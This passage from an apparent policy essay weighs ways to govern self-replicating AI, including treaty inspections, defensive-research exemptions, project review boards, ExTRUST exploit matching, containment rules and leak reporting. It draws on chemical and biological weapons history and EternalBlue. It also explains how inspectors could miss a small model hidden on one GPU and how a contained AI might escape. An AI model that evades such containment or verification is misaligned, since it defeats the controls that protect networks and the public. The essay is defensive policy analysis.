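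Rivals may also cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how countries could check one another's compliance, acknowledges that states may refuse to limit their AI if they cannot trust others to do the same. But owning a replicating AI offers little defence against someone else's. A country could protect itself better by dividing its networks well, and it could retaliate with other weapons. The fear of cheating is therefore a stronger reason to keep up with the research than to keep a finished weapon.

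Secrecy is a harder problem. Inspectors who searched the NSA's servers for a replicating AI might learn which countries the agency spies on. No intelligence service would readily accept that, so the countries that matter most might never sign a treaty that required such inspections. A national ban on private developers avoids this problem because it needs no foreign inspectors.

A ban that keeps the state exemption would still remove many possible sources of a leak. In the invented example of ten companies and five governments, it cut the chance of a leak within ten years from 97% to about 40%. If the only alternative is no ban, the exemption is worth accepting.

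### No exemption, with inspections

To close the exemption, states would promise not to build or own replicating AI and would let others check that they comply. A state that kept its promise could not leak replicating AI, because it would have no copy for an employee to steal, a contractor to sell or a target to capture. The ban would fail if a state cheated without being caught.

The Biological Weapons Convention bound states but created no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 but ran a large secret weapons programme. In spring 1979, workers at a military anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines ran for several hours, and spores drifted over a ceramics factory and a nearby town. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental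 laboratory-origin outbreaks*. The true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most hospital records. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit that the military was responsible until 1992.

A government that breaks a ban has a strong reason to hide an accident, because reporting it would reveal the programme. An exempt state could warn people without admitting to a violation. This is an advantage of an exemption, but only if the state does warn them.

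The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their weapons and destroy them under the supervision of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). By July 2023 the inspectors had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes that members had declared (OPCW, 2023). The United States finished last, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. Even great powers will therefore give up weapons they already own, though slowly.

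The inspectors had much less success with weapons that a state had not declared. Syria joined the convention in 2013, under threat of Western military strikes, after a sarin nerve agent attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. Inspectors verified the destruction of all the chemicals Syria had declared and shipped abroad, and of 27 production facilities. But they never accepted the declaration as complete, and the rights group SNHR counts 20 amendments to it by October 2024.

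Bashar al-Assad's government fell that December. In May 2026, with the new government's help, inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. Syria had declared 26 locations, but more than 100 others may have been involved in its chemical weapons programme, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. Russia, Assad's former ally, told the Security Council that the finds needed careful, depoliticized checking. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported that Syria had destroyed at least 42 bombs by September, its first such effort since 2014.

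Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of any facility in another member's territory, declared or undeclared, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Stopping one takes a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council. No member had ever demanded one before doubts arose about Syria, and none did then. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, suggests that governments feared the political risks, and that a failed inspection could have damaged the procedure.

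Instead of conducting a challenge inspection, the OPCW sent missions that depended on Syria's consent. The United States responded to chemical attacks in 2017 and 2018 with air strikes. Masterson (2021), of the Arms Control Association, was still urging states to set a precedent for challenge inspections.

A replicating AI would be much harder for inspectors to detect than a chemical weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state protect unrelated secrets during a challenge inspection by covering equipment and logging off its computers. That is a sensible compromise when inspectors are looking for a tank of sarin, but it would stop them from finding an AI stored on one of those computers.

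Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections of data centres can often replace verification technology that does not exist yet. This could work for a leading model, which needs a large data centre. But a government could test a small open model and a harness on a single GPU in an ordinary office, where data centre inspectors would miss it.

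People inside the programme might reveal it. The West learned much of what it knew about the Soviet biological weapons programme from defectors, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore includes ways to protect whistleblowers from their own governments.

Inspections can be useful even if they miss some violators. Suppose a full treaty binds the five governments in the earlier example and one of them secretly keeps its programme. At a yearly risk of 1%, the chance of a leak from that programme within ten years is about 10%. Even if secrecy tripled the yearly risk, the chance would be 26%, still well below the 40% if all five were exempt.

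### Defensive research at declared sites

A narrower exemption would let states possess self-replicating AI only to test defences, and only at sites they had declared to the other parties. Staff could not release it on anyone else's network. Any copy outside those sites would be a violation, whatever its purpose, because inspectors can establish the location of software more easily than its owner's intentions.

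This would almost completely stop leaks through capture by a target. Buckeye probably captured tools that an agency had used against it, but a state that never attacked with its replicating AI would give targets nothing to capture. A short list of sites would also limit how many contractors had copies.

The purpose rule would be much weaker than the location rule, because defensive research can resemble work on a weapon. Soviet scientists made their vaccine strains resistant to antibiotics so that doctors could give patients both together, according to *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union*. The same resistance in a lethal strain would make a weapon that is harder to treat. Defensive and offensive work on replicating AI would lack even this difference in strains, because a realistic test needs the same program that an attacker would use.

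The United States has had a defence-only policy for germs since 1969, when President Nixon ended offensive work and ordered existing stocks destroyed (*Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*). Yet the US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) traces the spores in the 2001 anthrax letters to a single flask at the army's defence laboratory. Jeffrey Taylor, then the US attorney in Washington, said the sender took spores from the flask, then regrew, purified and dried them.

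If the investigators were right, an inspector visiting the laboratory that summer would have found nothing wrong, because the site was not secret and the flask was there for permitted research. An insider needed only a small sample because anthrax can be regrown, and copying software is far easier than growing anthrax.

Knowing the source helped afterwards, because few people had had access to that flask and investigators could check each of them. But they didn't establish the link until 2007, and before then they had publicly pursued the wrong scientist. An AI laboratory could trace a leak faster by putting slightly different marks in each copy of its weights, though this would only identify the careless or dishonest owner, not recover the copy.

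Declaring a site does not make it secure either. In Syria, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location that the new authorities had already reported to the OPCW. After Assad fell, Israel bombed Syrian weapons sites to keep their contents from people its foreign minister called radicals. A declared laboratory in an unstable country could also change hands suddenly, and bombing it would not destroy copies already taken.

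### A review of each state project

A government could also keep its exemption but require every project to be approved by a board modelled on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. An agency that wanted to build a replicating AI would have to explain why a weaker system would not do, where it would keep the weights and harness, and when it would delete them. The board would include outsiders with security clearances. Each approval would expire after a year, and the board could cap the number of systems the government owned.

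A review reduces the number of weapons that could be stolen, but it doesn't block any particular way of stealing them. In the invented example, if boards stopped three of the five governments' projects, the chance of a leak within ten years would fall from about 40% to 18%. The other two projects would be as exposed to a dishonest administrator as before.

Outside members would make the board less dependent on agencies that want the tools, but they would still have to rely on each agency's own account of its security.

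Refusing an AI project would also protect people less than refusing to retain a software vulnerability. When the existing board decides against retention, the software's maker can issue a patch, which protects people even from attackers who already know the flaw. Refusing an AI project only avoids adding another source of replicating AI, and does nothing about replicating AI elsewhere. Because the board's decisions would be secret, a refusal would not reassure a rival government either.

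### Comparing exploit stockpiles without revealing them

*EXTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system that would let rival states cooperate on exploits despite this secrecy, by finding vulnerabilities that more than one of them holds. The paper assumes that a state will be more willing to disclose a flaw that someone else also has, because the flaw is less useful for attack and leaves the state's own computers exposed.

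Suppose the United States holds flaws A, B and C, and China holds C and D. Both would benefit from learning that the other has C, but neither will show its list.

Each government first describes every flaw in a fixed format that lists the type of programming mistake, the affected product and the name of the faulty function. A standard formula called a hash function turns each description into a 256-bit number. The same description always produces the same number, and nobody can recover the description from the number.

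Simply exchanging the numbers would be unsafe. China could write thousands of plausible descriptions, hash them and look for the results on the American list. The United States would not notice, because China could do this on its own copy. An early version of ExTRUST, which kept the numbers in a shared database, was vulnerable to the same kind of guessing.

The improved version uses multi-party computation, in which several computers exchange scrambled data to calculate an agreed result without revealing their inputs. It works in three steps:

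1. Each state adds random dummy entries to its list until all the lists are the same length, so that nobody can see how many flaws a rival has.
2. With each entry, the state submits two random keys, one meaning "only you have this" and the other "someone else has it too".
3. The computers compare all the entries and publish one key for each.

Everyone sees the published keys, but only the state that chose a key knows which flaw it belongs to. The United States and China both learn that C is shared. The United States also learns that China has not listed A or B, and China learns that the United States has not listed D. Neither learns what else is on the other's list. If five states took part, those holding C would not learn which other states held it.

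Reinhold and colleagues estimate that a run for five states with up to 500 flaws each would take about 31 minutes. Ten states would need more than two hours. They timed a random calculation of the right size rather than a finished system, but governments could easily wait much longer for an answer.

Matching the descriptions is harder than the cryptography. Two experts may describe the same flaw differently, and the system then misses the match. Reinhold and colleagues prefer missed matches to false ones, which could lead a state to give up a flaw that nobody else had. They leave to future work how often independent experts would produce the same description.

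Multi-party computation hides a state's entries but does not check that they are honest. A government could leave out its most valuable flaws, or submit a guess to learn whether a rival had a particular one. If two states enter the same flaw, neither has to disclose it, so each might keep it secret and hope that the other discloses it.

ExTRUST does not carry over directly to replicating AI. Two teams can find the same length error in Windows, but two models trained separately have different weights even if they can do the same things. The system could match identical copies of a stolen model file, but they would stop matching once somebody retrained one of them, even slightly.

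A match between models would also achieve less than a match between exploits. When two states hold the same exploit, disclosing it leads to a patch that makes every copy less useful, including stolen ones. There is no patch for a model, so both states would have to delete it, and neither could tell whether the other had kept a copy on a portable drive. States could still use ExTRUST to compare the vulnerabilities that their AI systems find, which would make the software they all depend on safer.

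### Containment, leak reports and prepared countermeasures

A ban could let states own replicating AI but require them to guard it, report any loss and prepare for an escape. A state could adopt these duties alone, without foreign inspectors or a rival's agreement, so this may be the easiest option to put in place.

Containment rules would require an isolated network with a slow outgoing connection, and two people present whenever anyone handled the files. The laboratory would store the harness separately from the weights, so that one theft would not yield a complete system. The controls would run outside the machines that the AI could reach, as in Guan and colleagues' experiments. These rules would make theft by an employee and accidental escape less likely. They could not prevent a target from capturing the AI if the state used it in an attack, so they would work best with a ban on use.

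The reporting duty should begin when an agency suspects a loss, even if there is no evidence that anyone has used the stolen system. The report should go to a body outside the agency, because officials might conceal a loss that is reported only internally. At Sverdlovsk, the authorities knew about the outbreak and invented another cause for it. Outside reporting would still miss losses that an honest agency failed to notice.

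Countermeasures have to exist before the leak. After the anthrax letters, about 10,000 people at risk took antibiotics as a precaution, which was possible because effective drugs already existed. For replicating AI, the laboratory could write down the signs of an infection and the flaws its system tends to exploit, and agree with companies that rent out GPUs on how to cut off copies. It would rehearse using this package and update it whenever it changed the system.

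The package would also be worth stealing, since a list of exploitable flaws helps attackers as much as defenders. It would describe the laboratory's version of the AI, so parts of it would become obsolete if thieves changed the harness or replaced the model. It would help most in the first days, before they had time to make those changes.

### The options applied to EternalBlue

For comparison with EternalBlue, the table treats each option as a rule about exploits, in force from 2012.

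| Option | Would it have prevented the leak? | Would it have shortened the exposure? | Would it have limited the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption, with inspections | Yes, if the NSA had obeyed | Yes, by up to five years, if the rule required disclosure | Yes, through early patching |
| Defensive research only | Probably | Yes, by up to five years | Yes, through early patching |
| Outside review | Only if the board had ordered disclosure | Perhaps | Perhaps |
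| ExTRUST | No | Perhaps, for a related flaw | Slightly |
| Containment, reports and countermeasures | Perhaps, if an insider was the source | Yes, by some months | Yes |

Inspectors would have had almost no chance of finding a one-megabyte exploit at the NSA, so compliance with a ban would have depended on the agency's lawyers and staff, some of whom already worried about keeping the flaw. That might have been enough in the United States, but it would give little assurance that Russia or China was complying.

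Limiting the state exemption to defensive research would have been unusually effective against EternalBlue. The best defence against a known flaw in Windows is to tell Microsoft, so an agency barred from attacking with EternalBlue would have had little reason to keep it. Replicating AI is different because no single repair ends the danger, and a defensive laboratory could reasonably want to keep its system for years.

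ExTRUST could have helped with the flaw behind EternalRomance. Buckeye was using that flaw by March 2016, a year before the patch, so comparing American and Chinese entries might have produced a match if both countries had entered the flaw honestly and described it in the same words. There is no evidence that Buckeye had the EternalBlue flaw, but Microsoft's engineers might have found it while fixing the EternalRomance flaw, since both were in the old file-sharing code.

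A reporting duty would have made the most difference if the NSA already suspected in August 2016 that thieves had its Windows tools. If the warning came in January 2017, Microsoft seems to have prepared the patch in about two months. Had that work started in August, computer owners would have had more than six months to install the patch before WannaCry, instead of two.

A prepared countermeasure could have been a finished report for Microsoft, a way to detect EternalBlue's network traffic, and an agreement to release free patches for Windows XP as soon as the tools became public.

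None of the options would have kept NotPetya out of the Ukrainian firms that installed the poisoned accounting update.
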